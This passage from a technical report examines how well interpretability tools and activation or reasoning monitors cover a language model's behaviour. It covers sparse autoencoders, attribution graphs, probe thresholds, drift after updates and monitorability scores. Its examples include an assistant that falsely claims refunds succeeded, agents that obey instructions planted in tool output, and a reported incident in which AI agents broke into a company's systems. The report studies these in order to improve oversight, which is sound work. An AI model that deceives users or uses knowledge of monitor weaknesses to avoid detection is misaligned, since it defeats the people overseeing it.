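No AI company appears to publish an interpretability-coverage figure for its live systems, although some may track one internally. Anthropic used interpretability tools on each transcript in its audit of Mythos 5.2, but those transcripts came from tests rather than customers.

The closest published indicator was proposed for fraud detection rather than language models. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) defines an "Explainability Debt Score" as the share of decisions for which no available method gives a good enough explanation, and reports it for a system that processed 50,000 transactions a day. Half of an explanation's quality score depends on how much of the prediction its main features account for. The other half depends on whether two common explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, agree, and on whether similar decisions get similar explanations over time. When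 auditors arrived, the debt score was 0.23 overall but 0.62 in the highest-risk category, a problem that the system's accuracy of 98.46% did not reveal.

Splitting the score by level of risk is a good idea that the retailer could copy. The evidence for the score itself is weak, because it comes from one author and one system, and some of the figures conflict. Pathak reports that the score rose steadily by 0.008 a week and reached the limit of 0.25 in week 52. That rate adds up to 0.42 over a year, so the score would have had to start below zero. The score also covers only explanations of decisions, because SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction and do not examine the model's internal features.

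### What a sparse autoencoder reconstructs

A model's activation at one layer, for one token, is a long list of numbers. Each number usually responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A common type works in three steps:

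1. An encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score for the current activation.
2. A selection rule keeps the highest scores and sets the others to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, by its score and adds up the results.

Training brings this sum as close as possible to the original activation. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and try to name the feature, for example "refund" or "tool error". A transcoder is similar, but it reconstructs the output of one of the model's processing blocks from that block's input.

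The usual measure of success compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary. Let *y* be the original activation, *ŷ* its reconstruction and *ȳ* the average activation. The fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = E‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² / E‖*y* − *ȳ*‖²,

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries and E is the average over many tokens. The variance explained is 1 − FVU. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always giving the average.

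Unexplained variance is based on squared errors, which makes the errors look smaller than they are. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examined public autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small model. These autoencoders keep 16 of 32,768 features for each token, and one of them leaves 12.5% of the variance unexplained. Since √0.125 is about 0.35, its typical error is about 35% as large as the activation's typical distance from its average.

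Loss recovered measures how well the model works when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. A language model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Researchers measure the loss with the original activation (*L*₁), with the reconstruction (*L*₂) and with the activation set to zero (*L*₀), and calculate

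loss recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*₂) / (*L*₀ − *L*₁).

If the three losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0, the autoencoder recovers 98% of the loss. Even so, the rise from 2.0 to 2.2 lowers the probability of the correct token by about 18% on (geometric) average. The percentage is high partly because setting the activation to zero raises the loss so much. If researchers replaced the activation with its average instead, and the loss rose only to 4.0, the same autoencoder would recover 90%. A loss-recovered figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

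### What the remainder contains

The unexplained part varies across a model's layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained transcoders on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. Their best one left 27% of the variance unexplained on average. When they allowed every layer the same number of features, the figure was under 4% in the last layer but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the middle layers use more features reduced their unexplained variance by less than two percentage points.

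Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features in a dictionary cut the unexplained share by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the share would take roughly 76 times as many features. This estimate is rough because they tested only a fourfold range of sizes, but it suggests that a larger dictionary alone will not soon eliminate the unexplained share.

Some of the remainder consists of concepts that have no feature in the dictionary. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call the unobserved part of a model's mechanisms "dark matter". When they asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitalization, the model refused. They could not trace the origin of the refusal because nearly everything their method found on the scrambled words was unexplained error. The prompt was very different from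 the tool's training text. An attacker's messages may be too, so coverage measured on ordinary text could greatly overstate coverage on attacks.

People may also not understand an activation that the tools can reconstruct. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested 56 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M. For each feature, they tried to pick out the one text in five that did not activate it. They were right 65% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The test has the advantage of needing no written explanations, but the human judges were the researchers themselves, and features of larger models may be easier or harder to understand.

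Many other evaluations ask a language model to write an explanation of each feature and then score the explanation. *DECODE* (2026) points out that a low score may come from a poor autoencoder or from a poor explanation. Explanations can also be wrong even when they seem obvious. Ameisen and colleagues studied features for addition, where they could check every pair of two-digit numbers. They had first taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9.

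A feature may not activate on every case its label describes, even if the label is correct. A narrower feature can activate in place of a general one on some cases, so the general feature ends up covering something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". If the retailer monitored a feature called "refund promised", it could miss refund promises about gift cards because a narrower feature activated on those instead.

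### Tracing computation with attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps which features influenced which others as the model produced one token, so it shows how the model used its features and not only which ones were active. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features instead, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

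Building such a graph takes four steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later processing block.
2. Run the prompt and record which features are active. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the model's, so that the totals match exactly.
3. Calculate the direct effect of each node on each later one. For a feature, this is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection.
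4. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the final token.

Error nodes have no inputs, so an analyst tracing a path back must stop on reaching one. Two scores measure how much of the graph avoids these nodes.

The **replacement score** is the share of all influence on the final token that can be traced back to the prompt through features alone. To calculate it, researchers take the size of each effect, ignoring its sign, and scale the effects entering each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the table of these scaled effects, the total influence along paths of every length is

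*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

The replacement score is the sum of the entries in *B* that give the influence of the prompt's tokens on the final token. The rest of the influence starts at error nodes.

The **completeness score** measures influence one step at a time. For each node, researchers calculate the share of incoming influence that does not come from error nodes. They then average these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the final token.

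Completeness is usually higher because it counts the explained parts of partly explained paths. Suppose every node on a path receives 90% of its input from features or the prompt and 10% from errors. The completeness score is 0.9, but after five steps only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence traces back to the prompt.

Zhuo and colleagues published the following averages for Qwen3-8B in November 2026, based on 100 prompts.

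| Transcoder | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but comes second on both graph scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths around the error nodes. A team could therefore raise its replacement score by activating more features, although the larger graph would be harder to read.

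The prompts also favour easy cases. Zhuo and colleagues used only prompts for which the model correctly predicted the next token, and left out those where that token had appeared earlier in the text. A false refund claim is an error, so these averages may not apply to it.

Analysts usually work with less than the full graph. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the default setting reduced a graph from 236 nodes to 55, which lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. The simplified diagrams in published case studies leave out even more.

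Neither score accounts for attention, the part of a model that moves information from one token to another. The method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so they create no error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it attended to the letter B next to the correct answer, but not how it had recognised that answer as correct. A graph could therefore have a perfect replacement score and still leave out the step that matters. When the refund assistant claims success after a failed refund, that step may be how it came to ignore the payment software's reply, which probably depends on attention.

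In March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the method, estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They added that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is subjective and more than a year old, but it measures usefulness more directly than either graph score does. A retailer that built graphs for 40 false refund claims might learn something from about ten of them, if its prompts were no harder than the ones the researchers tried.

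### Whether the scores predict usefulness

A tool can reconstruct activations well and still be a poor guide to what the model does, partly because small errors add up from layer to layer. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When they ran the model with the transcoder in place of the original blocks, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of the test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on easier text.

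A team that chose between autoencoders by variance explained or loss recovered could also pick the less useful one. *SAEBench* (2025) tests autoencoders on several tasks as well as on reconstruction. Matryoshka autoencoders, which arrange features in a hierarchy, were much better at separating concepts from each other, despite slightly worse reconstruction. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output had about the same loss as others but did notably worse on several SAEBench tests.

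The SAEBench tests are proxies too. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot check directly whether a high score reflects a good set of features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) warns that a noisy test can lead researchers to adopt changes that are not improvements and to overlook real ones. It proposes checking the tests on an artificial model built from about 16,000 known features, where researchers can compare each score with the truth. This can show whether a test gives high scores to good sets of features, but not whether those features help anyone find a fault in a deployed model.

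In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with simple probes for detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Probes trained on the raw activations did better than probes restricted to autoencoder features, particularly on kinds of message missing from the training data, and the team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A simple probe doesn't reconstruct activations, so its variance explained is zero, yet it was more useful for detecting this harm. An autoencoder could still be more useful for finding problems nobody has named, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect.

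More recent work supports using autoencoder features to study behaviour. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the effects of single features add up. For each prompt, they removed random combinations of the 16 most active features, measured how the model's output changed, and tried to predict each change by adding the effects of the individual features. In one grammar task with Mistral-7B, the sums left 2.2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 12.0% when the researchers divided the same part of the activation along random directions instead. The learned features gave better predictions in all 18 combinations of model and task.

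This is good evidence that the features are more than arbitrary labels, but it does not validate the coverage scores. Ma and colleagues found that their measure and reconstruction quality differed in a matched comparison of six autoencoders. They kept the unexplained remainder fixed in every test, so the results give no information about what it contains. Simple addition worked less well when they combined features to steer the model's answers to difficult questions. Its predicted ranking of the combinations had a 0.59 correlation with the true ranking, and allowing for interactions between pairs of features raised the correlation to 0.78.

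### Graphs decided at the margin

Li's study, also from November 2026, found a weakness in attribution graphs built from sparse autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features. Such a graph lists the features that were active on the original prompt and estimates how their values would change if a researcher altered an earlier feature. The estimate assumes that the same features stay active, but features just below the cutoff can easily replace those just above it.

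Suppose an autoencoder keeps two features, and a researcher removes a feature from the previous layer. Removing it lowers the score of feature B by 0.2.

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Value according to the graph | Actual value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Feature B drops out and C takes its place. The scores barely changed, but the graph is wrong about both features.

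Li found that, in five public pairs of autoencoders for small Pythia models, removing one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for most of the total change. Reducing a feature by only 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

Li's remedy, the margin graph, estimates the new score of every feature and then repeats the selection. This cut the median error in one pair from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

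The margin graph was more accurate than the standard graph but worse at predicting what the model would do. Li put each graph's predicted feature values back into the model and measured how closely they reproduced the intervention's effect on a grammar task, in which the model must choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237.

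The reason is that the unexplained remainder changes along with the features and corrects for them. When one feature replaces another, the decoded features change by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's activation does, and a change in the remainder cancels the excess. Li's test kept the remainder as it was before the intervention, so nothing cancelled the excess. An analyst therefore cannot treat the remainder as harmless noise.

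The features in a graph also depend partly on chance. Li trained autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points and tried to reconstruct one autoencoder's graph from another's. The reconstruction score, where 1 is exact, was 0.85 with all the second autoencoder's features available but fell to 0.47 with only the features it had selected. Most of the drop came from features just below the cutoff.

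These results come from models far smaller than any commercial assistant, and the test of the model's output used one task and one pair of autoencoders. The problem was also much smaller in an autoencoder without a fixed number of active features, where the standard graph's error was 0.075. Li did not test cross-layer transcoders, so the percentages cannot be applied to the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Still, the study shows that a graph can become more accurate about features while becoming less accurate about behaviour. This is a serious objection to using any score based on features alone to measure how well people understand a model.

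### Which coverage figure to use

The retailer's best coverage indicator is the share of each named harm that its tools catch. For false refund claims this is 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%, so the retailer can say that the probes caught about 665 of last week's 1,000 false refund claims. It should also publish the zeros for the nine harms without a probe. To calculate these figures, it needs an independent estimate of how often each harm occurs, based on a random sample that staff have checked, and a test of each probe's sensitivity on the retailer's own traffic. The list of 12 harms omits any that nobody has thought of, so even the overall figure of 17% may be too high.

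Traffic coverage supports only the narrower claim that the probes were running. If it fell from 95% to 60% overnight, staff would know that something had broken and that a fall in alarms that day was not evidence of fewer problems. They should report traffic coverage separately for each channel and language.

Variance explained and the two graph scores are better suited to researchers comparing tools for the same model, with the same number of active features and the same prompts. An investigator can also use them to decide when not to rely on a particular graph. If most of the influence on a false refund claim comes from error nodes, staff should look for the cause in the logs instead.

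A model can have a hidden problem even when an autoencoder reconstructs its activations well, because variance measures how large a signal is and how often it occurs, not how much harm it does. Suppose one direction in the activations matters only when the assistant is about to make a false refund claim. If it appears on 0.1% of tokens and accounts for 5% of the variance on those tokens, it makes up about 0.005% of the total variance. An autoencoder could miss it entirely and still explain 99.995% of the variance.

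Even with perfect reconstruction, somebody would still have to recognise the problem among the features. One person spending ten minutes on each of 32,768 features would need about three years of full-time work. Ameisen and colleagues also caution that a transcoder with no error on its training text might compute its results differently from the model and fail on unfamiliar inputs. A more direct test is to plant a known fault in a model and see whether investigators can find it with the tools.

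## Validating monitors that read activations and reasoning

To calculate its coverage figure for false refund claims, the retailer assumed that its probe catches 70% of the cases it checks. That percentage depends on the probe, on how engineers turn its output into an alarm, and on how many false alarms the staff can review.

### From a score to an alarm

A probe becomes an alarm in four steps:

1. The probe gives each token a score. The simplest kind multiplies every number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.
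2. Software combines the token scores into one score for the whole task, for example by taking the average or the maximum.
3. If the combined score is above a threshold, the software raises an alarm.
4. A person or a second model reviews the case and decides what to do.

The operational unit is the task, conversation or request for which one alarm leads to one review. For the retailer, it is a conversation, because a staff member reads the whole conversation whether one reply or five set off the alarm.

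Suppose the probe runs on all traffic and gives each conversation a score from 0 to 1, and each review takes three minutes.

| Threshold | False claims caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Review time per week |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 2,540 hours |
| 0.80 | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% | 535 hours |
| 0.95 | 400 | 999 | 28.6% | 70 hours |

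The probe is the same in every row, but its sensitivity ranges from 40% to 90%. The row the retailer can afford depends on how much each review costs. Software can check refund claims against the payment records almost for free, so a low threshold may be practical for them. If the assistant says it has "passed this on to the team", a person may have to investigate, and the retailer would need a higher threshold.

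### Why AUROC does not describe an alarm

Researchers usually summarise a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true case above a random harmless one. If *S*⁺ is the score of a random true case and *S*⁻ that of a random harmless case, then

AUROC = P(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ P(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻).

The second term counts a tie as half a success. This number measures how well the probe ranks cases across all thresholds, including many that would produce far too many false alarms.

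For example, two probes might be tested on 100 harmless conversations and 10 false claims. Probe A scores all 10 false claims above 90 of the harmless conversations but below the other 10, so its AUROC is 0.90. If the retailer tolerates false alarms on 5% of harmless conversations, the threshold is above the score of every false claim, and probe A catches none of them. Probe B scores five false claims above every harmless conversation and the other five above only 60 of them. Its AUROC is only 0.80, but it can catch half of the false claims with no false alarms.

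Real monitors can also differ little in AUROC but greatly in the share of requests they catch. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) compared monitors for high-stakes requests, such as medical emergencies. Adding activations to a text-based monitor raised its AUROC from 0.940 to 0.957. With thresholds set to allow at most 5% false alarms, the share of high-stakes requests it caught rose from 38% to 64%.

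AUROC can fall while alarm performance improves. To predict whether a model would refuse a request, Gao trained a probe to rank cases well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. The experiment was exploratory because Gao had already seen the test results. A version designed for the 5% setting did worse than the original.

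### Repeated checks and the size of the calibration set

A false-alarm rate means little until the operator says what it is a share of. Suppose the retailer's probe checks each of the assistant's ten replies in a conversation, and each check of a harmless reply has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401,

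or 40%. The retailer would have to review about 400,000 harmless conversations a week. To keep the rate for a whole conversation at 5%, each check could have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.5%.

Replies in the same conversation are seldom independent, so the retailer cannot predict the number of reviews from the false-alarm rate per reply. With a 5% rate per reply and ten replies per conversation, 5% of conversations would be flagged if false alarms always occurred on all ten replies or none, and 50% would be flagged if no conversation had more than one. The retailer's engineers need to set the threshold using the highest score from each conversation.

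They also need enough harmless conversations to set it. Suppose they collect *m* independent harmless conversations and put the threshold at the highest score among them. This goes wrong if all *m* conversations happen to come from the lower-scoring 95% of harmless traffic, because more than 5% of new harmless conversations will then score above the threshold. The chance of that is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the engineers need

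0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, which gives *m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4,

so they need at least 59 harmless conversations. This is the same reasoning as the rule of three. A limit of 10% requires 29 conversations and a limit of 0.1%, which would suit the retailer better, requires 2,995.

A random sample of 2,995 conversations will contain about three false claims. If the probe works, those three will score among the highest, so staff must find and remove them or the threshold will be too high. The calculation also assumes that future conversations resemble the sample. Meeting the minimum doesn't establish sensitivity, since a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% may also miss every false claim.

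### The operational-validity audit

Gao applied these rules to four prediction tasks. In three of them, Gao used separate cases to train the monitor, set its threshold and test it. The next table shows the monitors that combined activations with text. Each setting is the highest false-alarm rate that the threshold should allow.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting | Actual false alarms at the 10% setting |
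|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| The agent will obey planted instructions | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% |
| A browser task will fail | 0.871 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold | Not applicable |

The exception was the refusal task, where 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the benchmark's training data. On the other 762, the combined monitor caught slightly fewer refusals (71% at the 5% setting and 77% at the 10% setting) than the table shows.

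The browser task had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold, fewer than the 29 needed to limit the false-alarm rate to even 10%. A system without a valid threshold raises no alarms, which could be misreported as a rate of zero.

The third row comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the text that a software tool returns to an agent contains planted instructions. The monitor reads the agent's activations just after it has received this text and predicts whether the agent will carry the instructions out. Gao ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, ten times on each case and treated the ten attempts together as one operational unit. Of the 82 cases that produced usable results, 38 contained at least one attempt in which the agent obeyed, and 75 contained at least one in which it did not. (Thirty-one cases contained both.)

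The probe with the best AUROC on this benchmark used the average activation over the whole request. Its AUROC was 0.92 for individual attempts, but it detected none of the 38 positive groups of ten attempts at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting. The AUROC and detection counts therefore use different units. Gao had designated this probe as a secondary analysis before the test.

Other monitors raised too many false alarms. Their thresholds were meant to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10%, but a probe on the last token raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and a text-only monitor and the combined monitor each did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the last-token probe would have produced 14 or more false alarms only about once in 570 tests. The two sets therefore probably differed in some way that affected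 the scores. The cause is not specific to activations, since the text-only monitor's rate also exceeded 10%.

The test produced only 38 positive cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance, so Gao labelled the result as having insufficient support. Detecting none of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%, and the 95% interval for the 18.7% figure runs from 11% to 29%. The results also depend on which attempts are counted. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case, the text-only monitor caught 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 when all ten attempts counted.

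The AgentDojo test also covered only one agent model and one type of planted instruction, and Gao chose the four tasks rather than sampling them, so the audit cannot show how often probes fail in practice. Gao does not conclude that they generally fail, and activations clearly helped on the first two tasks at the 5% setting. More generally, the audit found that the alarm performance of these monitors could not be predicted from their AUROC scores.

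### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

A model computes its activations from its input, so in principle a sufficiently good reader of the same text could find everything a probe finds. The main advantage of a probe is that it needs little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared these probes with language models prompted to classify the same requests.

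Legitimate security questions can look much like attacks, so the tests included both, as well as ordinary traffic. The researchers summarised the results as a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. All the probes in the next table were trained only on short inputs.

| Classifier | Weighted error | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, very long prompts | Attacks missed, several turns | False alarms, very long ordinary prompts |
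|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 0.2% |
| Selected probe | 2.6% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe | 3.5% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% |
| Averaging probe | 6.2% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Maximum-score probe | 38.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |

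The selected probe performed almost as well as the two larger language models at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost. According to the paper's text, another of its probes outperformed all the language models, but the paper's main table shows lower errors for Flash and Pro than for any probe.

The long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, show why the second step, combining the token scores, matters so much. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score 1, and every other token scores 0. If the prompt contains only the attack, the average score is 1, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is about 0.0001, far below any useful threshold. This dilution explains how a probe can miss 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones.

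Taking the maximum avoids the dilution but gives every harmless prompt 900,000 chances to set off an alarm. The maximum-score probe in the table caught every attack in a long prompt but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe calculates a weighted average for every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest, so a single odd token has less effect.

As an alternative, Kramár and colleagues tried training on long inputs. For an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, this reduced the weighted error from 3.5% to 2.4% but required 22 times as much computation. No design was best on every kind of input, and multi-turn conversations remained difficult for all the probes that performed well on other inputs.

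The most practical result came from combining the two kinds of classifier, so that the probe decides the clear cases and a language model reads only those with intermediate scores. One such combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and sending 8% of cases to Flash reduced the error further. The error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini, partly on the basis of this work.

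The retailer could use the same arrangement, with its probe passing uncertain conversations to a grader, but it should not expect the same results. The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. At the retailer's volume, that rate would produce about 7,000 false alarms a week, or seven for every false refund claim.

### Rechecking a probe after a model update

A probe learns from the activations of one version of a model, and an update may change what those activations mean. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models and tested them, without retraining, after 12 kinds of model update. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. The study covered 2,520 combinations of probe and update.

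| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantised model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantisation stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. It is meant to keep the model's behaviour the same, which probably explains why most probes continued to work. Fine-tuning trains the model further to change its behaviour, and it can move the activations away from the pattern the probe learned.

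Some probes were much more fragile than others. The AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that detect requests that should be refused. Some of the fine-tuning had trained the models to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain the difference.

Alarm performance often fell further than the AUROC suggests. For high-stakes requests, the median loss of AUROC over all updates was only 0.014, but the share of cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. An update that raised every score by the same amount would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same, but more harmless conversations would cross the threshold.

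The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed. New probes that Duan trained on these models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a way to reuse the old probes without labels, which was to run the old and new models on the same texts, calculate how to convert the new activations into the old ones, and give the converted activations to the old probe. The conversion failed when Duan deliberately mismatched the pairs of activations, as expected if it relies on a real correspondence between the models.

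This method repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard was fairly lenient. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. Many did better, and the probes for personal information returned to 0.85 or 0.86, about their original level. But Duan did not show that the repaired probes would work as alarms at their old thresholds. After fine-tuning its model, the retailer should therefore measure the probe's sensitivity again and reset the threshold on fresh harmless conversations, even if the label-free repair appears to have worked.

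### Small numerical differences

The same model can also produce slightly different activations on the same input. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition, and a graphics processor may change that order depending on how many requests it handles at once. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether these differences affect 768 probes on three open models, using different batch sizes and number formats.

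Only 0.076% of verdicts, about one in 1,300, differed between two runs for probes that read the end of the prompt, compared with 2.8% for probes that read the twentieth token of the model's reply. Most of this increase occurred because rounding changed which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chose, so it wrote different words. Where the replies had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with about 0.15% where Khatri found no difference in the tokens.

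Most of these changes did not show up in overall accuracy, which moved by an average of only 0.3 percentage points at the twentieth token because the verdicts changed in both directions about equally often. The retailer's weekly count of alarms should therefore be fairly stable, but staff investigating one customer's complaint need the stored text and the original score, because regenerating the reply may produce a different verdict.

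Khatri's probes classified the sentiment of film reviews and detected spam, which are easier tasks than detecting a false refund claim. The batches contained at most 16 requests. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to rounding because they work at low false-alarm rates and on harder cases. The retailer can measure its probe's sensitivity by running it on the same stored conversations under two different server settings.

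### Monitorability and its score

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's later analysis indicated that a monitor reading the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging evidence that the monitor could have detected one serious incident, but it does not show how many false alarms the same monitor would have raised in an ordinary week.

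Monitorability is how well a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to measure it in 2025, and later studies have adopted their score. In its simplest form, it multiplies the two measures of a detector's accuracy:

score = sensitivity × specificity.

A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its specificity is 0. One that flags nothing also scores 0, because its sensitivity is 0. Random flagging scores at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, when it flags half of all cases.

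Like AUROC, the product of sensitivity and specificity does not show how many false alarms a monitor will raise. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity scores 0.89, as does one with those figures reversed. On the retailer's traffic, the first would flag 9,990 harmless conversations a week and the second 99,900. Anyone who publishes the product should also publish the sensitivity and specificity.

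### Testing whether a monitor finds the cause

Guan and colleagues also developed a version for tests in which researchers change the prompt. It measures whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the model. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the calculation and identifies a weakness in it.

Suppose the retailer tests its assistant on 1,000 failed refunds. With the normal prompt, the assistant falsely claims success in 200 of them. Staff then tell the assistant, in a new line of the prompt, that customers prefer good news, and false claims rise to 500. The monitor reads the reasoning behind those 500 claims and flags the new line as an influence on 240 of them, or 48%.

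It would be unfair to expect the monitor to report an influence in all 500 cases, because some of the claims would have occurred anyway. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the rates of false claims without and with the added line, the smallest share of the 500 that the line could have caused is

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6,

or 300 claims. Guan and colleagues divide the observed detection rate by this share and cap the result at 1:

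adjusted sensitivity = 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.80.

The full score multiplies this by the geometric mean of two specificities. One is measured on cases where the line was present but the assistant made no false claim, and the other on cases without the line. If the specificities are 95% and 98%, the score is 0.80 × √(0.95 × 0.98) = 0.77.

Fu and colleagues prove that the adjusted sensitivity is an upper bound on the share of caused claims that the monitor detects. The figure of 80% would be correct if the line caused exactly 300 claims and all 240 reports concerned those 300. But up to 200 reports could concern claims that would have occurred anyway, leaving only 40 among the 300. The lower bound is therefore

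(0.48 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.13.

The true figure could be anywhere between 13% and 80%, and running more tests of the same kind would not narrow this range. The two bounds are equal only if the behaviour never occurs without the added line, so the retailer would learn more from a test in which the assistant almost never makes the false claim under the normal prompt.

The choice of bound can change a study's conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained several models to describe the influence of such changes more openly in their reasoning, and both versions of the score generally improved. On one set of logic problems, however, training the small model Qwen3.5-4B raised the score based on the upper bound by 12 points and lowered the one based on the lower bound by 6. A reader who saw only the first number would think the model had become easier to monitor.

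### How scores vary with the model, its training and the monitor

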